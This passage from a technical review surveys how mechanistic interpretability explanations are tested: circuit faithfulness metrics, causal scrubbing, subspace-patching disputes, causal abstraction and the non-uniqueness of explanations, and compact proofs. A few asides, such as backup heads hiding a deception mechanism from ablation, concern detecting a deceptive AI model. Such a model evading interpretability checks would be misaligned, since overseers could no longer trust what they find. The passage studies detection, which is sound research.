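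Wang and colleagues also used the explanation to predict a new failure. If the model relies on repetition to rule out "John", repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause raised the error rate from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. With an extra sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent. They admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. Even so, a successful prediction on a new kind of input is better evidence than another ablation on the original templates.

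### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues scored their circuit against three criteria. F(C) is the average logit difference when they mean-ablate every head outside the circuit C, with the means taken over sentences that contain three different names. F(M) is the average logit difference for the whole model.

**Faithfulness** is measured by |F(M) − F(C)|, the gap between the model's score and the circuit's, which should be small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87 per cent of the model's score of 3.56.

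**Completeness** requires the circuit C and the model M to behave similarly after researchers remove the same heads from both. For every set K of heads in the circuit, the gap |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small, where the backslash means "without". Suppose a model has two identical circuits, either of which can produce the answer, and the proposed circuit includes only one of them. The proposed circuit is perfectly faithful, but if researchers remove its heads from both sides, it has nothing left while the model still works, so the gap is large. Wang and colleagues found small gaps for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads, but when they searched for the worst sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference.

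**Minimality** requires every head to matter in some setting. For each head v, there should be a set K such that removing v as well as K makes a large difference, measured by |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|. Every head passed, but for some the difference was only about 1 per cent of the original score.

A circuit can meet one of these criteria and fail another. A smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's score, closer than the full circuit, yet it failed the completeness test even on random sets of heads. The scores cover only attention heads, because Wang and colleagues left the feed-forward blocks running throughout. The model could not do the task with all the feed-forward blocks after the first layer removed, so the 26 heads are at most the attention part of the mechanism.

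### Causal scrubbing and hypothesis tests

A circuit can meet all three criteria even if researchers have misdescribed what its heads do. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests the description. Researchers say what information each activation carries, then replace that activation with one from another input that should carry the same information. If they are right, the behaviour should survive. If the S-inhibition heads sent only the position signal, their outputs on a sentence with different names in the same positions should work just as well. Wang and colleagues' random-name experiment amounts to this test, and the fall from 3.55 to 2.45 shows that the heads send more than position.

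The full method separates every path from input to output so that researchers can replace activations on each path independently. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the method impractical.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria for circuits into statistical tests. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

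- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit and the model are about equally likely to score higher. With the tolerance they chose, the circuit should win on 40 to 60 per cent of prompts.
- **Independence.** Once researchers remove the circuit, the remaining model's scores bear no relation to the original model's scores.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection from the circuit matters more than removing an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant connections for comparison, the researchers add random paths to the circuit.

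Two circuits that programmers wrote into transformers by hand passed all three tests. Of four circuits that researchers discovered in trained models, the induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing Python documentation passed the minimality test. The indirect object circuit and a circuit for choosing a later year in phrases like "from 1973 to 19" failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the connections in the indirect object circuit, and about half of those in the year circuit, with little loss of faithfulness.

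The equivalence test is strict, because a circuit that is very slightly worse on every prompt will fail it. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test detected no reliable violation. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often either test would miss a real violation.

Shi and colleagues also devised two easier tests that compare a circuit with random ones. They call a circuit *sufficient* if it is more faithful than at least 90 per cent of random circuits of a given size. The indirect object circuit was more faithful than random circuits containing up to 90 per cent of the model's connections, so chance does not explain its score. A circuit is *partially necessary* if removing it does more damage than removing a random circuit. All four discovered circuits passed this test when the random ones came from the rest of the model. But under resampling, removing the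 indirect object or year circuit did more damage than removing the whole model. They therefore warn against judging a circuit only by how much damage its removal does.

### Heads that compensate

Path patching had identified the three name movers as the heads that contribute most directly to the correct answer. Yet when Wang and colleagues ablated all three, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. The fall was small because eight heads that had contributed little began to push the output more strongly towards the correct name, and the negative name movers pushed against it less. Wang and colleagues suspect that these changes result from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network and so trains the model to work without them. They did not test this explanation.

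Ablation measures how well the model can do without a component, which can differ greatly from how much the component does when present. An experimenter who looked only at the 5 per cent fall would therefore wrongly conclude that the name movers hardly matter. The kidney raises the same problem in the debate about mutual manipulability. For safety, this mistake is most dangerous when someone ablates a suspected mechanism for deception, sees no change, and concludes that the model does not use it. Removing the mechanism might even activate a substitute that was inactive when researchers first looked for one.

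### Scores that depend on the ablation

Miller and colleagues re-examined the 87 per cent faithfulness score. Wang and colleagues had mean-ablated whole heads at particular token positions, but each of these choices had reasonable alternatives. Ablating connections instead of heads raised the score substantially, to a median well above 100 per cent at the original token positions. Scores were lower when they used resampling instead of mean ablation, or ablated at every token position instead of particular ones. Some combinations produced scores below 0, meaning that the supposed circuit made the wrong name more likely than the right one.

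The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 4 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 111 per cent, while averaging the two percentages gives 150 per cent. Wang and colleagues used the first calculation, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gave much higher scores. Scores varied between prompts too, with the middle half spanning as much as 50 percentage points and a few outliers reaching tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit can therefore have a good average score and still behave differently from the model on many sentences.

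Miller and colleagues do not recommend a single correct ablation, because the choice partly defines the behaviour being explained. Zero ablation removes the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to include the components that work this out. Mean ablation over similar sentences supplies that information, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Both behaviours are legitimate to explain, but a faithfulness score means little unless researchers report which ablation they used, and scores from different ablations are not comparable.

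### A direction the model may not use

Patching a single direction is more precise than patching a whole component, but it has its own problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate it in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that copies a number x from input to output. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 × the first unit + 2 × the second + 1 × the third. The third unit carries the signal. The first is disconnected because its output weight is 0. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but its value is always 0.

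We now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units, (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The activations on the two inputs are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). They differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and produces (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had changed the stored number. Yet neither unit carries x to the output in normal operation. The patch changes the output because the disconnected unit differs between the inputs, and patching along this direction adds part of that difference to the dormant unit, which affects the output.

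Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used *distributed alignment search*, which trains a direction so that patching it has a desired effect, to look for the position signal in a feed-forward block that the indirect object study had found unimportant. Patching this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7 per cent, but only by 13.5 per cent after they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the block's output. Patching the entire block slightly increased the logit difference. Patching a direction in the vector that passes between layers reduced the difference by 140.7 per cent, reversing which name had the higher logit, and by 127.5 per cent after a similar removal.

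Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the removal test to the third hidden unit, which everyone agrees carries the signal. After removing the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output, they patch from 5 into 1 and get 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct unit would fail the test.

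This objection depends on whether one rescales a direction after removing part of it. Removing part shortens the direction, and Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1. Rescaling the remainder to that length makes the output 5 again, but this also happens with the disputed direction. The small network therefore can't show that the test distinguishes good directions from bad ones. Makelov and colleagues call the network's labels artificial, because rotating the three hidden units would make the disputed direction the one that carries the signal.

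The results on GPT-2 small matter more, but Wu and colleagues object to the measure used. Patching the disputed direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They add that a logit difference can halve without changing the answer, for example if the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a consistent partial effect is important because several components often contribute to one signal, and three such effects together would change the answer.

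Both sides accept that patching the direction changes the logits, but they disagree about whether this reveals something about how the network computes. The strongest evidence that it doesn't is that replacing all the block's activations with those from a sentence with the names reversed did not move the model towards the wrong name. It should have done so if the block normally carried the position signal. Patching only one direction creates a mixture of activations that ordinary sentences may never produce, which the matching condition for mechanisms is meant to exclude.

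### Locating, editing and steering

To support a claim about where a model stores a fact, researchers often edit that place and show that the answer changes. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether this is good support. They took 652 facts that the language model GPT-J gets right and located each one by causal tracing. This method adds random noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer gives the right answer. It then restores the original activations a few layers at a time and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns.

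Hase and colleagues then used the editing method ROME to change a feed-forward block's weights so that the model would give a false answer. If facts are easiest to edit where the model stores them, editing at a layer should work best for the facts that tracing locates there. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13, and at most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. Other editing methods gave similar results. When they redesigned the editing task to resemble causal tracing, tracing did predict success, but the choice of layer still predicted it much better.

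This shows that a successful edit is poor evidence for where a fact is stored, since edits also succeed outside the place that causal tracing identifies. It does not show that causal tracing finds the wrong place. Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation by showing that ROME's edits are close to an intervention on one direction, which can work through a dormant pathway whether or not the block stores the fact. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the edits had almost no effect.

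Steering and editing can also work on the tested prompts and fail on others. Makelov and colleagues found that directions trained on sentences with only a few names may not work on new names, so they tested theirs on new names, objects and templates. Wu and colleagues criticise Makelov and colleagues' factual recall experiment for training each direction on a single pair of facts, which may result in a direction that produces one particular answer. They also report that, in earlier work on a reasoning task in the chat model Alpaca, patching along trained directions had the predicted result about 85 per cent of the time, even on inputs unlike the training examples.

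A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also say that the tower is in Italy, but Makelov and colleagues cite work showing that edits often fail to change such related answers. Hewitt showed that steering with the same direction at different strengths can produce different behaviours. A developer who steers a model towards refusal on one list of requests therefore has evidence only about similar requests at similar strengths.

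### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Faithfulness scores also guide automated searches for circuits, so a misleading score can lead researchers to choose the wrong explanation. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked how often this happens. To test a circuit alone, researchers replace the signals it normally receives from the rest of the network. The circuit's components then compute from altered inputs, so the test measures how they behave in artificial conditions. Geng and colleagues call this *context distortion*.

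They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits on two measures. Faithfulness was how closely a circuit's probabilities for possible answers matched the whole model's on 100 prompts. Behaviour was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model, even when that answer was wrong, on 100 different prompts. For the year task, they instead counted any year that was late enough as correct. A pair was misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score had the lower behaviour score.

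They first made the circuits themselves, by swapping components in and out of known ones, so that no search method could cause the misrankings. On four tasks in ordinary language models, faithfulness measured with resampling misranked 4.4 to 7.8 per cent of pairs of these circuits. On the year task, the rate rose from 4.4 per cent with resampling to 53.4 per cent with zero ablation, and the circuits that faithfulness favoured gave the right kind of answer 25.5 percentage points less often on average.

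Geng and colleagues then ran four automated methods. ACDC removes connections one by one, EAP and EAP-IG estimate each connection's importance from gradients, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. On the same four tasks, faithfulness misranked these shares of the pairs of circuits that each method produced, with the average loss of behaviour in percentage points in brackets:

| Method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
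|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

The resampling column is the fairest comparison, because Geng and colleagues always measured behaviour under resampling. Its error rates are high, but the losses are small. With 100 test prompts, one percentage point is one prompt. Many of the errors are choices between circuits that behave almost equally well, but among the misranked pairs of handmade circuits on these tasks, 333 of 2,879 involved a loss of at least 5 points under resampling. Two other common ways of scoring faithfulness produced similar error rates for the automated methods, so changing the formula does not solve the problem.

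To test whether context distortion was responsible, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs that faithfulness had misranked on both sets of prompts and that differed in behaviour by at least half a point. The pairs came from the automated methods and from comparisons between their outputs and the known circuits. The researchers left the circuits unchanged and restored some of the signals that the circuits would have received from outside in the whole model, trying up to 50 random selections for each pair. A repair counted only if the same selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. They repaired 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that came from resampling. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 per cent of the groups of outside connections was enough.

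With fifty attempts, a close ranking could reverse by chance, although requiring success on new prompts makes this less likely. The experiment is good evidence that the altered context contributes to the errors. It does not provide a better score, because the restored signals may contain information that the circuit could not compute itself, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. Their measure of behaviour also comes from circuits running in an altered context. The "better" circuit in a pair is better at reproducing the model's answers, but its mechanism may be no closer to the model's.

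### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Claims about interventions often concern three properties. A component is *necessary* if the behaviour fails without it. This shows that the model depends on the component under the tested conditions, but a component that supplies something every task needs also counts as necessary. The test can also miss important components, such as the name movers, which contribute much to the behaviour even though the model can perform it without them.

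A circuit is *sufficient* if it produces the behaviour when researchers ablate everything else. Faithfulness measures sufficiency. Sufficiency shows that the circuit can produce the behaviour given whatever information the ablation leaves in place, but it doesn't show whether other circuits can too.

An intervention is *specific* if it changes the target behaviour and leaves other behaviours alone. Hase and colleagues, for instance, check whether editing a fact about Paris also changes the model's answers about Marseille. Specificity rules out that the intervention simply damaged the model. But a component can belong to a mechanism without being specific to it. For example, the induction heads in the indirect object circuit also continue repeated sequences.

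Experiments could show that a circuit's heads are necessary, sufficient together with the rest of the circuit, and specific to the task without settling which algorithm the circuit runs. The S-inhibition heads, for example, might make later heads attend less to the name "John", or less to whichever name is in second place. On ordinary sentences both mechanisms give the same answer, and ablating the heads would disable either one.

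Wang and colleagues could tell that the model uses both only because they built sentences in which the two instructions conflict and patched activations between them, a form of interchange intervention. This did not show what the position signal encodes. When they patched in signals from sentences with longer openings but the same distance between the two mentions of "John", the logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57. The signal therefore seems to encode the distance between the mentions and not their absolute positions, but Wang and colleagues say they do not have a complete account of it.

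## Mathematical results on whether an explanation is unique

Wang and colleagues could distinguish two possible algorithms because they found sentences on which the two gave different answers. Researchers who study very small networks can go further and test every candidate circuit. Many candidates usually pass, and a theorem shows that almost any algorithm passes if the standard is loose enough.

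### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction relates a simple algorithm to a network. The algorithm has a few variables and a rule for computing each one from earlier ones, and a map links each variable to part of the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable and changing the part linked to it always have matching effects.

Suppose a network receives three numbers, a, b and c, and outputs their sum. A researcher proposes that it first works out s = a + b and then adds c. To test this, the researcher runs the network on two inputs:

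- The *base* input is (1, 2, 3), so s should be 3, and the output is 6.
- The *source* input is (4, 5, 8), so s should be 9, and the output is 17.

The researcher then runs the base input again, but replaces the activation that should hold s with its value from the source run. This is an interchange intervention. If the activation holds s, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. If it held only a, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If it held b + c, the output would be 1 + 13 = 14.

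*Interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree:

IIA = pairs of inputs with matching outputs after the swap ÷ pairs of inputs tested

The intermediate sum s can be spread across several neurons. Suppose a layer has two units, u = s + 3c and v = s − c, and the network outputs (u + v)/2. The base input gives (u, v) = (12, 0) and the source gives (33, 1). Swapping u alone produces 16.5, and swapping v alone produces 6.5, so neither unit passes the test. But the researcher can convert the activations into s = (u + 3v)/4 and c = (u − v)/4, swap s, and convert back. The units then become (18, 6) and the output is 12, which passes the test.

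This conversion is an *alignment map*, a reversible way of re-expressing a layer's activations. Distributed alignment search, the method at issue in the dispute over Makelov and colleagues' results, learns such maps and in its standard form allows only rotations. Strict versions of causal abstraction also give each variable a separate block of the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that without this requirement, agreement under interventions does not show where the network represents each variable.

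### Counting the explanations of one network

An explanation is identifiable if no other explanation fits the evidence. Explanations of even simple networks can fail this condition. Suppose a network holds a, b and c in three separate units and adds them in one step. On an input with a = 1 and c = 3, replacing the first two units' values with those from a second input, (4, 5, 8), gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as an algorithm that starts with a + b predicts. Replacing the last two instead gives 1 + 5 + 8 = 14, as an algorithm that starts with b + c predicts. Both algorithms have an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1, although the network never computes either intermediate sum.

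*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, counts how many explanations of a network pass the field's usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed as "(A or B) and not (A and B)" or as "(A and not B) or (B and not A)". When both inputs are 1, the steps in brackets are both true in the first algorithm and both false in the second, so the algorithms are different accounts of what happens inside the network.

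| What might be unique | Test | Result for one XOR network |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit | It gives every correct answer after researchers delete the rest | 85 circuits pass |
| The reading of a circuit | Each neuron's activations fit a logic gate | About 536 readings per circuit |
| The algorithm | IIA of 1 | Both of the two candidates tried pass |
| The place where an algorithm runs | IIA of 1 | 159 mappings pass across the two algorithms |

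The circuits and their readings alone make 45,543 explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of such explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one reading of one circuit. The true numbers are higher, because these larger experiments covered only circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the network.

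Some of this variety is less worrying than the totals make it seem. The test for circuits did not require every part to matter, so two of the 85 may differ only by an unnecessary connection. Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion would exclude circuits with such connections, but Méloux and colleagues report that even choosing the sparsest circuits left more than one explanation. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, so an experimenter has few cases for telling explanations apart. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, although the decline stopped at about four gates.

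Making a network larger does not guarantee that it has only one valid explanation. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Nobody can repeat the full count on a language model. Other experiments address the statistical question of whether circuits in language models change when researchers repeat the same analysis.

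Researchers cannot test every combination of attention heads even in GPT-2 small, whose 144 heads form about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. More efficient searches may not help enough, because Federico Adolfi and colleagues (2025) showed that finding minimal circuits is computationally intractable. For this reason, Sun and Toneva (2026) do not require circuits to be minimal in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. Researchers therefore rely on approximate searches, which could miss the smallest circuit even if only one existed.

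### A map that can do anything

The power of an interchange test depends on which alignment maps researchers allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered what happens if they allow any reversible map. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a perfect causal abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as the set of all texts is.
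- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, there are activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each variable in the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild for a language model. For example, Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely produces different activations for different inputs, if we ignore rounding.

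The network that adds three numbers illustrates the proof. Suppose a researcher wants to show that the network computes a + b first, regardless of what it actually computes first.

1. Each input has its own activations, so the activations identify the whole input. The map can turn them into two new variables, x and y, each of which works as a serial number for the input.
2. Without a swap, converting the activations to x and y and back changes nothing. The network gives its usual, correct output.
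3. A swap combines x from the source (4, 5, 8) with y from the base (1, 2, 3). No ordinary run produces this combination, so the researcher can choose which activations the map converts it back into.
4. Together, x and y identify both inputs and therefore fix the algorithm's answer, 9 + 3 = 12. Some activations make the network output 12, so the researcher chooses those.

Repeating this for every pair of inputs gives an IIA of 1. But the researcher, not the network, added 9 and 3 and built the answer into the map. Choosing activations that produce 14 would have seemed to show equally well that the network computes b + c first. Because every algorithm can pass this test, passing it is not evidence for one algorithm over another.

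The theorem proves only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether they could find one by training flexible maps on a three-layer network. The network answers yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. Under linear maps, IIA fell substantially in the third layer for two of the three algorithms they tried, which might suggest that the network no longer held the relevant variables there. Under flexible maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. Even when the network had random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA above 80 per cent on this yes-or-no task.

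They found the same on the task with Mary and John. The algorithm they tested has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Flexible maps aligned it perfectly with Pythia language models whose weights were still random. The theorem does not cover these models, because they cannot do the task.

The trained maps were weaker in one respect than the theorem might suggest, because their IIA was low when the test sentences contained names absent from training. They had learned something about particular names rather than a general way of reading the order. Researchers can therefore expose at least some empty alignments by testing them on new inputs.

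### What linear maps restore

A linear map applies the same weighted sums to every input, as (u + 3v)/4 does, so it cannot map each combination of values independently, as a table of answers could. Its success therefore depends much more on the network than a more flexible map's does. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the most flexible map had almost perfect IIA from the random initial weights onwards. IIA under linear maps tracked the model's progress on the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

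In return, researchers must assume that the network stores the algorithm's variables along straight directions. If it stores them another way, a linear test can reject the correct algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives the example of small recurrent networks that store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and the symbol's place in the sequence in the vector's length. Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard, who wrote the paper in 2025, knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model at the time.

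Sutter and colleagues compare this to the older problem of deciding how flexible a probe should be, for which nobody found a principled solution. They advise using linear maps when there is independent reason to expect linear encoding, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

Linear maps can also pass a test for the wrong reason. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed that a map can join a direction that only separates the inputs to another that only changes the output. They invented a false rule of grammar, by which a male subject takes "is" and a female subject takes "are", as in "The woman next to the counter are". There is no reason to expect a language model to follow this rule, but they found a linear map under which swapping the subject's gender switched the verb between "is" and "are".

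Their second case is an explanation that a researcher might believe. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a one, unlike adding 18 and 11. If a model represents the carry, replacing its value in the first sum with its value from the second should change the answer from 91 to 81. A linear map produced such changes reliably in Llama 3.1 8B. But one direction in the mapped space only distinguished sums with a carry from those without, while another moved the answer up or down by 10. Ablating both lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so the model barely relied on them, unless other components compensated.

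These maps rotated the activations and then stretched two of the resulting dimensions. Stretching helps because it can make a small difference between inputs have a large effect on the output. Rotations alone had failed to align the carry, but the same researchers proved that rotations can also produce parasite features, under stricter conditions.

They also found that genuine and parasite features can be told apart by where ordinary prompts lie in the space. For the grammatical number of the subject, a genuine feature, ordinary prompts already lay in the regions that produce singular or plural verbs. For the parasite features, ordinary prompts lay outside the regions that changed the output, and only the swap moved them there. This test is close to the matching condition for mechanisms, which requires an experiment to use values that the part takes when the system runs normally.

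### Whether an explanation has to be unique

One reply to these results is that evidence doesn't have to single out one explanation. Joshi and colleagues call a quantity identifiable if the evidence determines it up to an equivalence class, a group of explanations that no available experiment can distinguish. In the addition example, it makes no difference whether the network stores s or 2s, because later weights can halve the number. How much the evidence determines depends on the data. If sentiment and topic always change together, for instance, no method can recover them separately from those examples.

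This deals with differences in labelling, but Méloux and colleagues had already excluded those by treating readings that only swap 0 and 1 as the same. Their remaining explanations differ in which logic gate a neuron computes, or in which neurons take part. These differences matter to someone who wants to know what a particular neuron does, rather than only that the network computes XOR.

Another reply is that several explanations can be true at different levels. "It adds three numbers", "it adds a and b, then c" and a full list of multiplications can all describe one network, each in more detail than the last. This is a good reason not to expect one explanation for all purposes, but it does not account for the XOR results, because Méloux and colleagues compared only explanations of the same behaviour at the same level. They acknowledge that science sometimes accepts rival explanations of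 this kind. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

The most practical reply is that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard partly agree. They concede that the network does implement the algorithm under an unrestricted map, because anyone who has the map can use it to control the network. They treat the theorem about unrestricted maps as a stronger version of an old argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose definition, almost any physical system carries out any computation.

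They add that people usually want to know what a network will do with new inputs or after more training, rather than explain a fixed list of inputs and outputs. A contrived map is unlikely to help with this. Geiger and colleagues cite Jing Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on unfamiliar versions of a task.

Control through a serial-number map is also of little use, because whoever builds the map must already know the right answer for every swap. The rival explanations of the XOR network agree on all four combinations of its inputs, but two explanations of a language model may agree on every tested prompt and still make different predictions about the next jailbreak. Testing a new prompt on which their predictions differ is then more informative than getting another perfect score on the old ones.

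### Comparing models without interpreting them

Sun and Toneva ask whether two models share an explanation, a question researchers may be able to answer without knowing what the explanation is. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This approach avoids matching one circuit to one algorithm, which Méloux and colleagues had shown to be ambiguous.

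To compare two models, the method makes variants of each by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the explanation intact. It then measures how close two networks are by how well a linear transformation converts one's activations into the other's. The resulting score, called congruity, is 0 if a model is always closer to its own variants than to the other model, and 1 if the other model is closer about half the time.

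Sun and Toneva tested congruity on transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups.

On the task with Mary and John, average congruity was at least 0.73 within both the GPT-2 and Pythia families, but 0.13 between them. This fits earlier studies, which found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models of every size. Researchers might therefore study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. But they need to know the circuit before they can make the variants used to calculate congruity, so a mistake about the circuit could affect the score. It is also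 unclear why two of the Pythia models resembled particular GPT-2 models more than expected.

### Using an explanation to prove something

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead judge an explanation by whether it shortens a proof about what the network does. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one attention head and no feed-forward blocks. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies what it attends to.

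A proof here guarantees that a network's accuracy over all possible inputs is at least some figure. It consists of a calculation on the weights and an argument that the result can never exceed the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure its length mainly by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation:

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
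| Brute force | Nothing about the mechanism | About 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The separate roles of attention and copying, and the fact that order hardly matters | About 34 million | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | More of the mechanism | About 2 million | 70.2% |

Someone who knows nothing about the mechanism has to run all 16.8 million inputs to prove how accurate the model is. Each general fact about the weights replaces many of these checks with one. For example, if the order of the numbers hardly affects the attention head, the proof need not check every ordering. A short proof is therefore a sign of understanding, provided that it guarantees more than a trivial bound, such as accuracy of at least zero, which anyone can prove in one line.

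The strength of the guarantee measures how accurate the explanation is. With ablation, the score depends on which values replace the unexplained parts of the network. A proof instead assumes that these parts take the most damaging values possible, so an explanation that leaves out something important yields a weak guarantee, however plausible it sounds.

This standard also deals with contrived alignment maps. A proof has to include every calculation it relies on, so a map that stores a separate answer for each pair of inputs would make the proof extremely long. Two different explanations might still yield equally good proofs, but the guarantee would hold with either one.

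The proof guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.31 per cent, so the model could still be wrong on nearly 800,000 of the possible inputs, and the proof does not identify which ones. The method also requires a formal definition of the behaviour. This is easy to write for "output the largest number", but nobody has a comparable definition of deceiving a user.

Gross and colleagues checked the approach on 604 more models with lists of other lengths. These networks are still very small, and the main ones have about 8,300 weights, compared with about 32 billion in Qwen3-32B. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for assessing the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation, and cites two later papers that use them, one from 2024 and one from 2025.

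Gross and colleagues identify the accumulation of small errors as the main obstacle to extending their proofs to larger models. Suppose the correct answer leads by 10 logits and each unexplained component could reduce the lead by at most 1. Three such components can't change the answer, but if there are twelve, the proof must allow for all of them reducing the lead at once. It then can't guarantee the correct answer, even if the errors nearly always cancel out in practice.

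## Experiments on networks whose mechanism is known

It is hard to tell whether a method has found the correct explanation of a language model, because nobody has that explanation to compare against. Researchers therefore also test their methods on systems they already understand. They apply a method as if they knew nothing about the system, then compare its result with what they know.

### A microprocessor studied like a brain

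*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. Other researchers had reconstructed the chip's 3,510 transistors and their connections from microscope photographs, accurately enough for a simulation to run video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were behaviours of an animal.

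"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes a lesion study that disabled a chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the remaining transistors were needed by only one game, so a neuroscientist might conclude that the chip has transistors specific to Donkey Kong.

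The measurements were correct, but it would be wrong to conclude that a transistor is specific to one game. The transistors make up simple parts such as adders, which any program can use, so a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs among these three games may be essential to a fourth. Showing that the transistor is necessary for a behaviour, and specific to it among the behaviours tested, does not show what the transistor does. The same mistake is possible with an attention head that matters for one task out of three. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if the processor were repeating a single arithmetic operation.

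Recordings were misleading too. Some transistors switched on at rates that varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although they had no direct role in setting it. Jonas and Kording suspect that the switching rates and the brightness both varied with the stage of the game. Another method found patterns of activity that followed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. But no method produced the explanation that engineering students learn, in which the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers to an arithmetic unit built from adders, which are made of logic gates.

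The chip experiment shows that lesions can suggest a false function for a part, but not how often ablation misleads researchers who study neural networks. Engineers designed the chip's parts to serve every program, whereas training may produce parts that serve only one task.

### A network that adds on a circle

The best-known fully analysed network does addition modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock face with 113 numbers. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the possible sums, and it learned to do the rest. They found that it turns each number into an angle and adds the angles.

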